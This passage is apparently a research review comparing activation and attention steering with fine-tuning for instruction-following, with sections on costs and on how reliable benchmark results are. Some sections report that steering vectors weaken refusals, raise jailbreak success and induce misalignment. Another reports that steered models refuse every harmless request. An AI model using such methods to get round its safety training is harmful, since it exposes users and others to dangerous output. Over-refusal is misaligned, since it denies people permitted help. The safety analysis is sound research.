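They built the JSON vector with the method of Stolfo and colleagues, including the coefficient rule, and added it at one layer. For the compliance vector, they paired 100 harmless requests with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, found the main direction that separates the two, and steered towards the helpful side at nine layers. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points, and the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests, from 18% to 1% in Gemma.

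Xiong and colleagues then gave the models the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and had a classifier judge whether each answer was harmful. With the JSON vector, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 rose from 0% to 11.5%. With the compliance vector, the share from Llama 3 rose from 2% to 38.5% (another table in the paper gives 4% and 36%). On a second benchmark, SorryBench, they measured how often the models refused harmful requests, in percent:

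| Model | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85 | 75 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 23 | 11 |
| Gemma 7B | 85 | 70 | 53 |

The exact refusal rates depend heavily on the judge. A second judge gave Llama 3 a refusal rate of 86% without steering and 30% with the compliance vector. The first judge, a small classifier, might also miss refusals written as JSON. The HarmBench result is better evidence that the JSON vector weakens safety training, because HarmBench counts an answer only if it contains harmful content.

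Steering also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. Under one automated jailbreak method, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 77% of the requests without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Under two less effective methods, the JSON vector raised the rate of harmful answers by 4 and 6 percentage points, but with 50 requests per test, those increases are only two and three answers.

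Xiong and colleagues think steering weakens safety training by changing the first few words of a response. A model usually goes on to refuse if it begins with "Sorry, I can't" and to answer if it begins some other way. A JSON answer starts with a brace, and models don't normally start refusals that way. As evidence, they found that steering changed the next-token probabilities most at the start of the answer and much less after a few tokens.

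They also suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. Suppose the model detects harm by computing a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ from its activation $\mathbf{h}$ and refuses if the score is above zero. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with coefficient $\alpha$ changes the score to

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

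If a request scores 3, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is −0.5 and $\alpha$ is 8, steering lowers the score to −1 and the model answers. In a t-SNE plot of Llama 3's activations, 58% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side with the JSON vector and 61% with the compliance vector. But on SorryBench, the JSON vector lowered this model's refusal rate by only 2 points and the compliance vector lowered it by 14, so the shift in the plot is a poor predictor of how much safety is lost.

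The compliance result is not very surprising, since the compliance vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The problem also seems fixable. When Xiong and colleagues built the vector from 50 harmless requests with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 36% for the original vector and 4% without steering. The JSON vector is more worrying because nothing used to build it concerns refusal.

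### Does any disturbance weaken refusals?

Xiong and colleagues compared steered models with unsteered ones, which doesn't show whether the JSON vector did harm because of what it represents or because any vector of that size would. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 random vectors, adding them one at a time at a middle layer while the models answered 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the models refused every request. With a random vector, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8%. The vectors added to Llama were long, at three quarters of the average length of an activation, but they lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than 1%, so an ordinary check of the model's abilities would probably have missed the problem.

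Features from a sparse autoencoder, which have a meaning that random vectors lack, also made Llama give harmful answers, 4.6% of the time on average. When Korznikov and colleagues compared features with random vectors at the same layer and strength on a single request, the features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused. Of 1,000 features, 817 led to a harmful answer on at least one of 100 requests, and the most damaging did so on 35. A feature that made the model comply with one kind of harmful request seldom did so for another, so a developer cannot establish that a vector is safe by testing it on a few examples.

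Random vectors probably don't weaken refusals by pushing directly against a refusal direction. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/64 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a random vector three quarters as long as the activation therefore moves the activation along the refusal direction by only about 1.2% of the activation's length. Korznikov and colleagues also found that their harmful features were almost at right angles to a known refusal direction. They suggest that steering disrupts the process by which the middle layers arrive at a refusal, which would explain why steering late layers did much less harm.

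For vectors that represent a trait, overlap with the refusal direction matters more. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. Combined with simple jailbreak prompts, the vectors raised the share of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Under one type of jailbreak, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made models less safe, while one that pointed towards it made them refuse harmless requests more often as well as harmful ones.

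Li and colleagues then removed the overlap. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\perp} = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Removing the overlap typically reduced the effect on harmful answers by only 15% to 25%, so it does not make the vectors safe, even though overlap predicts which ones are dangerous. Li and colleagues propose that later layers may restore the overlap, or that refusal depends on more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation, finding several distinct directions that control safety refusals about equally well.

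*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) claims that a vector for bullet points changes the format without disturbing safety because it lies at a large angle to the direction that suppresses refusal. That may be true of this vector, but given the results above, the angle alone does not establish it, because random vectors also lie at large angles to that direction.

Some of the JSON vector's harm therefore probably comes from disturbance alone. Its 11.5% in Llama 2 is higher than the averages for random vectors, but the models, requests and strengths all differ. A fair test would compare the JSON vector with a random vector of the same length at the same layer of the same model, and with a written request for JSON, which might itself make refusals less likely. Steering can also affect safety beyond refusals. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning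 conference ICML in 2026, finds that every steering method it tests often changes safety-related behaviours other than the intended one.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, deliberately fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, and obtained vectors that made the original models give harmful answers on many unrelated topics. Unlike an instruction vector, which is the difference in activations between two prompts in one unchanged model, these vectors are the difference in activations between two models reading the same prompt, so they carry the effects of the harmful training.

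### When the instruction is a safety rule

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested whether attention steering can make a model safer. They wrote system prompts that listed harmful topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any request about them, and to answer everything else. They then applied SpotLight to these instructions and tested seven models on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that sound harmful.

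SpotLight raised refusals of harmful requests by 6.2% on average, and refusals that used the rule's exact words by 9.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 9.4% and 28.3%, so much of that model's improvement was in wording, because it had already been refusing many of the requests in its own words. The models also answered 2% more of the harmless requests on average, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered slightly fewer.

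On the same test, PASTA made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request. This failure would not show up in a safety test with only harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on those.

Venkateswaran and Contractor blame PASTA's fixed bias and its choice of attention heads. The structure of the task probably also contributes. The rule lists the topics and gives the wording of the refusal, but only the request can show whether the rule applies. One of the harmless requests is "How to blow up on social media as an influencer?", where the words after "blow up" make the meaning clear. If steering takes attention away from those words, the model has less evidence that the request is harmless.

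A made-up example shows how the distinction fades. Suppose a model refuses when a weighted average of two numbers is positive. The first number comes from the rule and is 2. The second comes from the request and is 1 if the request is harmful, or −3 if it only sounds harmful.

| Weight on the rule | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 (refuses) | −0.5 (answers) |
| 90% | 1.9 (refuses) | 1.5 (refuses) |

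Putting more weight on the rule raises both scores but shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.4. PASTA can shift attention this far in the heads it steers, while SpotLight usually shifts it much less.

### Whose instruction does steering strengthen?

Attention steering amplifies whatever text is marked as the instruction, even if that text is harmful or comes from a web page or document that the model was only supposed to read. The risk is greater when a second model picks out the instructions, because it may include one that the user never wrote.

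Kang and Kim's method, DIRECTER, may be less likely to weaken safety training. It cannot override a confident prediction by the unsteered model, so it should preserve the start of a confident refusal, but this would need testing on harmful requests.

Developers usually want the system message, which they write themselves, to take priority over the user's message. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as a system message that requires JSON and a user message that requires plain prose. All eight followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict, but when the instructions conflicted, they followed the system message in anywhere from 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Steering therefore has little room to improve a model at the top of that range.

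Llama 3.1 8B ranked last, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to correct this with a steering vector. For each of four conflicts, they trained a linear classifier to predict which side the model would take from the activation at the end of the prompt. They averaged the classifiers' directions and added the result at layer 12. This raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, excluding broken answers. Each instruction appeared in the system message half the time, so a vector that merely favoured JSON could not have produced the gain.

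The direction that best separated the two outcomes barely worked as a steering vector, reaching 16%. Even with the successful vector, compliance stayed near zero in two of the eight arrangements of the four conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues built and tested that vector on the same four conflicts, so it may not help with others.

In an earlier attempt, steering did not favour the system message at all. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of China, with one source requiring fewer than five words and the other more than 30. The vector shortened the answer whichever source set the five-word limit. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of the source, but in this example it may only have made answers shorter.

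The best results come from V-Steer, which edits the stored values of both instructions. Zeng and colleagues also tested it on *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicts between system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and the output of tools. *IHEval* had already found that telling models which source takes priority brings no noticeable improvement. The scores are percentages, and "trained" refers to a method that fine-tunes the model for such conflicts:

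| Model | Unsteered | Priority stated in prompt | V-Steer | V-Steer and prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 |

V-Steer helped more with format than with safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score for following rules about the output from 17.8% to 70.8%, and the safety score from 15.2% to 39.1%.

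V-Steer can make a model favour either source when instructions conflict. Zeng and colleagues tested this with prompts in which, for example, a chief executive and an intern make incompatible demands. Unsteered models followed the higher-status source in 31% to 61% of cases. When V-Steer strengthened the lower-status one, this fell to between 8% and 23%. The method therefore depends on someone choosing the right source to strengthen.

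Steering also lowers scores on prompts whose sources agree. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on these prompts fell by only 2 points, but its scores in two safety categories fell from 66.2% to 57.6% and from 64.1% to 56.6%. A developer who steers every prompt in case it contains a conflict would therefore make the model somewhat less safe on prompts without one.

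## How does steering compare with fine-tuning in results and cost?

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by further training, can improve instruction-following more than attention steering. In Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on IFEval by 14 percentage points, compared with 2 to 7 for attention steering. But the reinforcement learning used tens of thousands of prompts and took about a day on eight GPUs. When a model must learn one behaviour from a few dozen examples, trained steering vectors often do better than light fine-tuning.

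### Training with rewards from a program

According to *VerIF* (2025), most earlier research taught models to follow instructions by having them imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or prefer the better of two answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). For many instructions, a program can check whether an answer complies, so developers can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which lets the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that pass.

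Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took requests from a public training set and attached up to six instructions to each. The model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and each answer earned a reward for the instructions it followed. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. In its usual form, an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the score

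$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a prompt has one instruction and 4 of the 16 answers follow it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful answer scores 1.73 and each failed one scores −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

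The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds by chance, as many models do. *VerIF* gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one fully successful answer was over 20% higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

A model that practises on IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction might learn only those. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They trained models on the IFEval kinds and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The table gives accuracy in percent:

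| Model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The gains of 15 to 28 points on IFBench are the better evidence that the models learned something general, although they still failed more than half the time. Training a base model to reason before answering worked better on new instructions, and the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained this way reached 53.7% accuracy on IFBench.

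It is less clear how much of this generalisation comes from reinforcement learning itself. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same Tülu model on the same prompts with DPO and with GRPO, the GRPO version scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only about 1 point higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

They also left out one category of instruction at a time. Accuracy on IFEval fell most without length limits or keywords and barely changed without upper and lower case. Steering vectors also work best on case, so the instructions that are easiest to steer may be the ones that least need dedicated training.

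### Training can overshoot too

Training with a reward that checks only the instructions can make a model neglect the question, as oversteering can. One training prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview" and several other keywords. The trained model ignored the question and repeated the keywords in bold.

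The damage was mostly to open-ended answers. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 2.3 points.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a second model that rates the whole answer. If $V$ is the reward from the program, $S$ the rating and $\alpha$ a threshold, an answer that earned any reward for its instructions gets

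$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } S \le \alpha \end{cases}$$

An answer that lists keywords can still pass the program's check, but it now loses half a point instead of gaining one. With this reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but accuracy fell to 86.1% on IFEval and 30% on IFBench. The model lost most of its gain on new instructions, though these scores come from a run of only 1,100 steps.

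### Steering and training on the same model

Direct comparisons of steering and fine-tuning on checkable instructions are scarce. The nearest substitute is to line up separate experiments on one model. These are the IFEval results for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct:

| Method | Score reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Pyatkin and colleagues) | IFEval accuracy | 74.7 | 89.1 |
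| DIRECTER (Kang and Kim) | average over prompts and instructions | 72.4 | 74.4 |
| SpotLight, tuned (Kang and Kim) | average over prompts and instructions | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| SpotLight (Venkateswaran and Contractor) | prompt-level, loose | 47 | 54 |

The starting scores show how much the set-ups differ, but that difference can't easily explain such a large gap between the two methods' gains. Training had an advantage on this test because the model had practised every kind of instruction in it. However, training produced just as large a gain on IFBench, where the model had no such practice.

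Trained steering vectors come closer to fine-tuning's results. Adding S-PSR, which learns a steering strength for each token, to the written instruction raised scores by 7 to 24 points in four other models. Those gains are in the same range as the gains from reinforcement learning, but they cover only format and language instructions, each with its own vector. When system and user messages conflicted, V-Steer combined with a prompt slightly outscored a fine-tuned method in three of four models.

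### Where steering ends and fine-tuning begins

Most comparisons use a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so they have few numbers to train. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-4 correction has only 32,768. A steering vector for a model of that width has 4,096.

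A related method, LoReFT, learns a change to the activations instead of the weights. With a single direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, it computes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$$

where training sets $\mathbf{w}$, $b$ and $\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{w}$ is zero and $b$ is the target $\bar{z}$, this becomes $\mathbf{x} + (\bar{z} - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$, which is exactly the coefficient rule of Stolfo and colleagues. The two methods then differ only in where the numbers come from, averages or training, and in which tokens they change, since LoReFT acts only on the prompt.

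Adding a constant steering vector to a layer's output closely resembles changing the model's weights, because it has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, a fixed vector that many layers can add to their output. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors to an older fine-tuning method that trains only biases. In practice, steering differs from fine-tuning because a user can switch it off or change its strength for each request.

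Several recent methods train steering vectors much as one would fine-tune a model:

- **ReFT-r1** learns one direction that serves two purposes. Its projection detects whether a token expresses a concept, and adding it makes answers that express the concept more likely. During training, the tokens where the concept is most active set the steering strength.
- **RePS** trains on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, the model should prefer the first answer, and with the direction removed from its activations, the second. An earlier method penalised the model for moving far from its usual behaviour, which works badly for unusual goals such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. RePS drops that penalty.
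- **HyperSteer** uses a second network to write the vector. As *HyperSteer* (2025) describes it, the network reads a written steering instruction and, in its best version, the main model's activations for the user's prompt. One network can serve many instructions, so there is no need to optimise a separate vector for each.

### Scores on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison of steering, prompting and fine-tuning. It tests 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or code with syntax errors, rather than checkable instructions. Each concept has 72 example answers that express it and 72 that do not.

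A language model gives each test answer a 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($c$), for relevance to the request ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question gets 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0, so a method cannot score well by oversteering. If the answer were partly relevant, with a 1 instead of the 0, it would get 1.5.

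Heyman and Vandeputte collected the results for vectors trained at layer 20 and added their own method, A-PSR, which steers every layer:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Steering vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | not tested |
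| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Difference-in-means steering scored far below fine-tuning. Trained steering methods closed the gap, and in the larger model all of them beat LoRA. A-PSR also beat the written prompt, though in the 2B model it did so by expressing the concept more strongly, and its responses were noticeably less relevant.

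LoRA fell further behind as models grew. On 100 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that LoRA scored 0.98 with RePS training, while a steering vector scored 1.27 and a prompt scored 1.55. They suggest that a longer search for good training settings might raise LoRA's score.

The test setup may also have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. LoRA learned each concept from only 72 examples. In the original test, the steering methods could also use the best of 14 strengths for each concept, while LoRA and the prompt had one attempt. Choices like these also affect how steering methods rank against each other. Sparse autoencoders scored only 0.151 and 0.191 in that test, but *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought them close to LoRA by using labelled examples to select and name the features.

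*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also found an advantage for steering with little data. It steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful answers and beat LoRA at every number of training examples it tried, with less harm to the model's other abilities. But neither truthfulness nor the Golden Gate Bridge is a format instruction. Vectors work much better on broad qualities than on exact text, so these results probably overstate how well steering would compare with fine-tuning on instructions like "use exactly six bullet points".

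How closely steering matches fine-tuning may also depend on whether the training brings out an existing ability or adds a new one. In image and video models, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering vectors could match the gains of reinforcement learning, but recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain from teaching a model to draw a fictional person. If reinforcement learning for instruction-following mostly makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, steering might produce much of the same improvement. The experiments described here don't show this for language models and checkable instructions.

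### Preparation and running costs

Fine-tuning costs more before the model is in use, and some forms of steering cost more afterwards:

| Method | Preparation | Extra cost while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | none | a few more tokens in the prompt |
| Difference-in-means | about 450 pairs per format, plus a search over layers | almost none |
| PSR | the same pairs, plus checked answers and a training run per instruction | almost none |
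| SpotLight | none, or a search for the target | 3% to 33% more time, or over twice the time |
| DIRECTER | none | about 20% more time per token, plus a delay at the start |
| Reinforcement learning | 60,000 to 100,000 prompts and about a day on eight GPUs | none |

The amount of data used for reinforcement learning varies between recipes, and *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses only 3,625 training prompts. One reinforcement learning run can cover dozens of kinds of instruction, while PSR needs a separate run for each. Examples in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, or under one cent per concept. The search for good settings can cost more than the data. Wu, Yu and colleagues made 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective on the smaller models, and 168 on the larger ones.

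Adding a steering vector takes nearly no extra computation at run time. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it takes about 4,000 additions per token at each steered layer, while the model itself performs roughly 16 billion operations per token. A LoRA correction adds no computation once merged into the weights. But a merged correction applies to every request, so a service that offers many corrections has to keep them separate and swap them, which takes extra computation.

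Estimates of how much SpotLight slows a model differ widely. Venkateswaran and Contractor reported that the average time for an IFEval answer rose from 3.70 to 4.91 seconds in Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.96 to 5.27 seconds in Granite 3.1 8B. Across four datasets, the increase was between 3% and 33%. Kang and Kim found that DIRECTER was more than twice as fast as SpotLight but produced about 16% fewer tokens per second than the unsteered model. That would put SpotLight at less than 42% of the unsteered model's speed.

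Both sets of measurements may be accurate. Venkateswaran and Contractor switched off batching and other optimisations for the unsteered model too, which makes any slowdown look smaller. They acknowledge that SpotLight rules out some caching optimisations and uses more memory. Kang and Kim wrote their own version of SpotLight because no official code was available, and it may have been slower than the original. For a service that already runs optimised software, Kang and Kim's figure is probably the safer estimate.

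SpotLight has to compute the attention weights twice, while DIRECTER can work with FlashAttention, a widely used program for fast attention, because it changes only the stored keys. DIRECTER's main slowdown comes before the first token, which took 1.16 seconds to appear, compared with 0.028 seconds without steering, because DIRECTER first tests the effect of steering each layer. With 32 layers, one extra 0.028-second pass per layer would account for about 0.9 seconds of the delay.

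The time DIRECTER spends ranking layers hardly matters for a long answer, but it could be most of the wait for a one-line answer. A user could skip the ranking and take the layers in random order, which kept more than half of DIRECTER's gain on IFEval. Steering uses little extra memory. The model takes about 15,400 megabytes, and generation added 185 with DIRECTER, 141 with SpotLight and 94 without steering.

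### Choosing between them

Someone who can use a model only through a chat window has to rely on the prompt. Fine-tuning requires access to training, but the resulting model runs on ordinary software, while steering requires changes to that software.

For a team that runs its own model, attention steering suits instructions that change with every request, and a trained vector suits a single format that comes up constantly. Fine-tuning makes more sense as the number of requests grows. Fine-tuning for a day on eight GPUs takes 192 GPU-hours. DIRECTER makes generation take about 20% longer, so it would add the same amount of GPU time to about 960 GPU-hours of generation, or 40 days of constant use on one GPU.

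Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs a program that can check whether each instruction was followed. Pyatkin and colleagues name this as a limitation, since many user requests have no simple check. Building a difference-in-means vector needs no such program, although choosing its layer and strength still requires some way to judge the answers.

Steering vectors can also suppress a behaviour better than prompts when users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by training vectors for 20 rules similar to IFEval's and subtracting them to prevent the corresponding behaviour. In Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 0.73 out of 2, while a written ban at the start of the prompt scored 0.28. On ordinary concepts without such attacks, written bans did better (1.26 against 1.03). They did not test fine-tuning against these attacks, so it might resist them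 equally well.

Steering can still help after ordinary instruction tuning, since nearly all the gains from SpotLight, DIRECTER and PSR came from models trained that way. But none of these experiments steered the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, and the gains might not carry over to them. Steering helps most when a model is able to follow an instruction but fails to. Reinforcement learning probably removes many of those failures, leaving harder ones such as keeping an exact ratio of statements to questions, where more attention to the instruction may not be enough. If a model already repeats keywords instead of answering the question, emphasising the instruction further could make its answers worse.

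## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Steering almost certainly helps some models follow written instructions, but how much it helps is uncertain. Two groups tested the same attention method on the same models, and for one model the first group found a gain of 10 points while the second found a slight loss. The main experiments on IFEval also used small or medium-sized models from 2023 and 2024, which miss more instructions than today's leading models.

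### Two baselines for the same model

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on Llama 3.1 8B, as did Kang and Kim. Both used IFEval prompts in which another language model had separated the task from the instructions. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's experiment, Llama followed every instruction in 42% of prompts without steering, and SpotLight added 9 points. In Kang and Kim's, it did so in 73.5% of prompts without steering, and SpotLight added 2.8 points with a target of 10% of the attention. At a target of 30%, Kang and Kim saw accuracy fall 13.8 points below the unsteered model, whereas Venkateswaran and Contractor found that accuracy on IFEval stayed fairly stable at targets from 10% to 40%.

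The two groups also share two Qwen models. Kang and Kim report only the average of prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy for these, so the table uses that average throughout (in percent, with a 10% target in Kang and Kim's runs):

| Model | Venkateswaran and Contractor, unsteered | With SpotLight | Kang and Kim, unsteered | With SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.5 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
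| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.0 | 60.0 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

Differences in model version and decoding don't seem to explain the gap, since both groups used the instruction-tuned models and always picked the most likely token. The difference in scoring should have pushed the results in the opposite direction, because Venkateswaran and Contractor used the loose score, which is more generous than the average of strict and loose scores that Kang and Kim used.

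The rewriting is a more likely cause. Both groups gave the rewriting model nearly the same instructions, but Venkateswaran and Contractor used Mixtral 8x22B and Kang and Kim used GPT-4o mini. Kang and Kim found that their rewriting lowered Llama's score by only 0.9 points. Mixtral's rewriting may have lowered scores more. If it dropped or altered an instruction, the checking program would still test for the original, and the model would fail even if it followed the rewritten prompt.

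An odd result from Venkateswaran and Contractor fits this. They describe rewriting IFEval but don't mention rewriting their other set, which has ten instructions per prompt. Models usually follow a smaller share of instructions when given more of them, yet six of the seven models followed a larger share on the ten-instruction prompts than on the rewritten IFEval, which has one to three per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, followed 59% on the ten-instruction prompts and 55% on the rewritten IFEval. The two sets contain different mixes of instructions, so this is only a hint.

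A limit on answer length could also have lowered the scores. Venkateswaran and Contractor do not report a limit, but their timings suggest short answers. Llama took an average of 3.70 seconds for an IFEval prompt and 3.68 seconds for a prompt from WildJailbreak, where many answers should be one-line refusals. In Kang and Kim's experiments, on a newer GPU, the first token took 0.028 seconds and the average answer had 387 tokens. If every token took 0.028 seconds, a model would generate only about 130 tokens in 3.7 seconds.

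A limit near that length would make even a good model fail every request for more than 400 words. That would help explain why Venkateswaran and Contractor's unsteered scores barely rise with model size, from 42% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen to 49% for a 72-billion one. In Kang and Kim's tests, by contrast, the average score rises from 63.9% to 81.6% between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Short answers might also hide the harm of a 30% target, since an oversteered model often starts well and goes wrong later. But the two groups used different hardware and software, so the limit remains a guess.

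Another possibility is that Kang and Kim's version of SpotLight works less well than the original, because they wrote it from the published description. A gross error is unlikely, since they checked their version by plotting the share of attention the instruction received in each layer alongside a variant that forces the share to equal the target.

The two Llama results are closer when compared by the share of failures SpotLight fixed, which was 16% in one experiment (9 of every 58) and 11% in the other (2.8 of every 26.5). The same comparison does not reconcile the results for Qwen 2.5 3B. Kang and Kim's baselines are more believable, partly because Pyatkin and colleagues measured a similar score for Qwen 2.5 7B (74.7%). On that evidence, adding SpotLight to a similar model should gain two or three points at best, and possibly none.

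### Are gains of two or three points real?

A gain of 2.8 points on IFEval's 541 prompts means that about 15 more prompts pass. Whether that could be chance depends on how many prompts changed in either direction. If steering fixes $b$ prompts and breaks $c$, McNemar's test is approximately

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a result is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96. With $b - c = 15$, this requires that fewer than 59 prompts changed. So SpotLight's gain passes if it fixed 30 prompts and broke 15, but not if it fixed 40 and broke 25. DIRECTER's gain of 5.3 points in the same model, about 29 prompts, would be significant unless more than 218 prompts changed. That is 40% of the benchmark, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

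Choosing settings on the test set can also inflate scores. Kang and Kim tried several strengths of SpotLight and PASTA on IFEval, kept the best, and reported its score on the same prompts. Suppose four settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 1 point. On average, the best of the four will look about 1 point better than it is. This makes SpotLight and PASTA, the rival methods, look slightly too good on IFEval, though the same settings may work badly on the other benchmarks.

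DIRECTER's ranking also depends on its settings. Kang and Kim used a plausibility threshold of 0.5 everywhere, and at that setting SpotLight beat DIRECTER on Qwen 2.5 7B by 74.9% to 74.4%. With a threshold of 0.3, DIRECTER scores 76.1%, above SpotLight. Differences this small are not a good reason to prefer either method.

The rewritten prompts are a bigger concern, because they give the steering method a clean list of instructions, which real users seldom provide. The unsteered model gets the same prompts, so the comparison with it is fair. But on these prompts DIRECTER beat the simpler method of putting asterisks around the instruction by 3.5 points (78.8% against 75.3%). On the original prompts, where Llama had to find the instruction itself, the lead shrank to 1.1 points (76.6% against 75.5%), or about six prompts.

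Kang and Kim also ran a test that works as a placebo, though they meant it for another purpose. They added a sentence about refusing risky requests to the start of a random fifth of the IFEval prompts and applied DIRECTER to that sentence. Emphasising it should not have helped the model follow unrelated instructions, such as those about commas or bullet points, but accuracy rose from 69.1% to between 71.3% and 74.0%, depending on the threshold.

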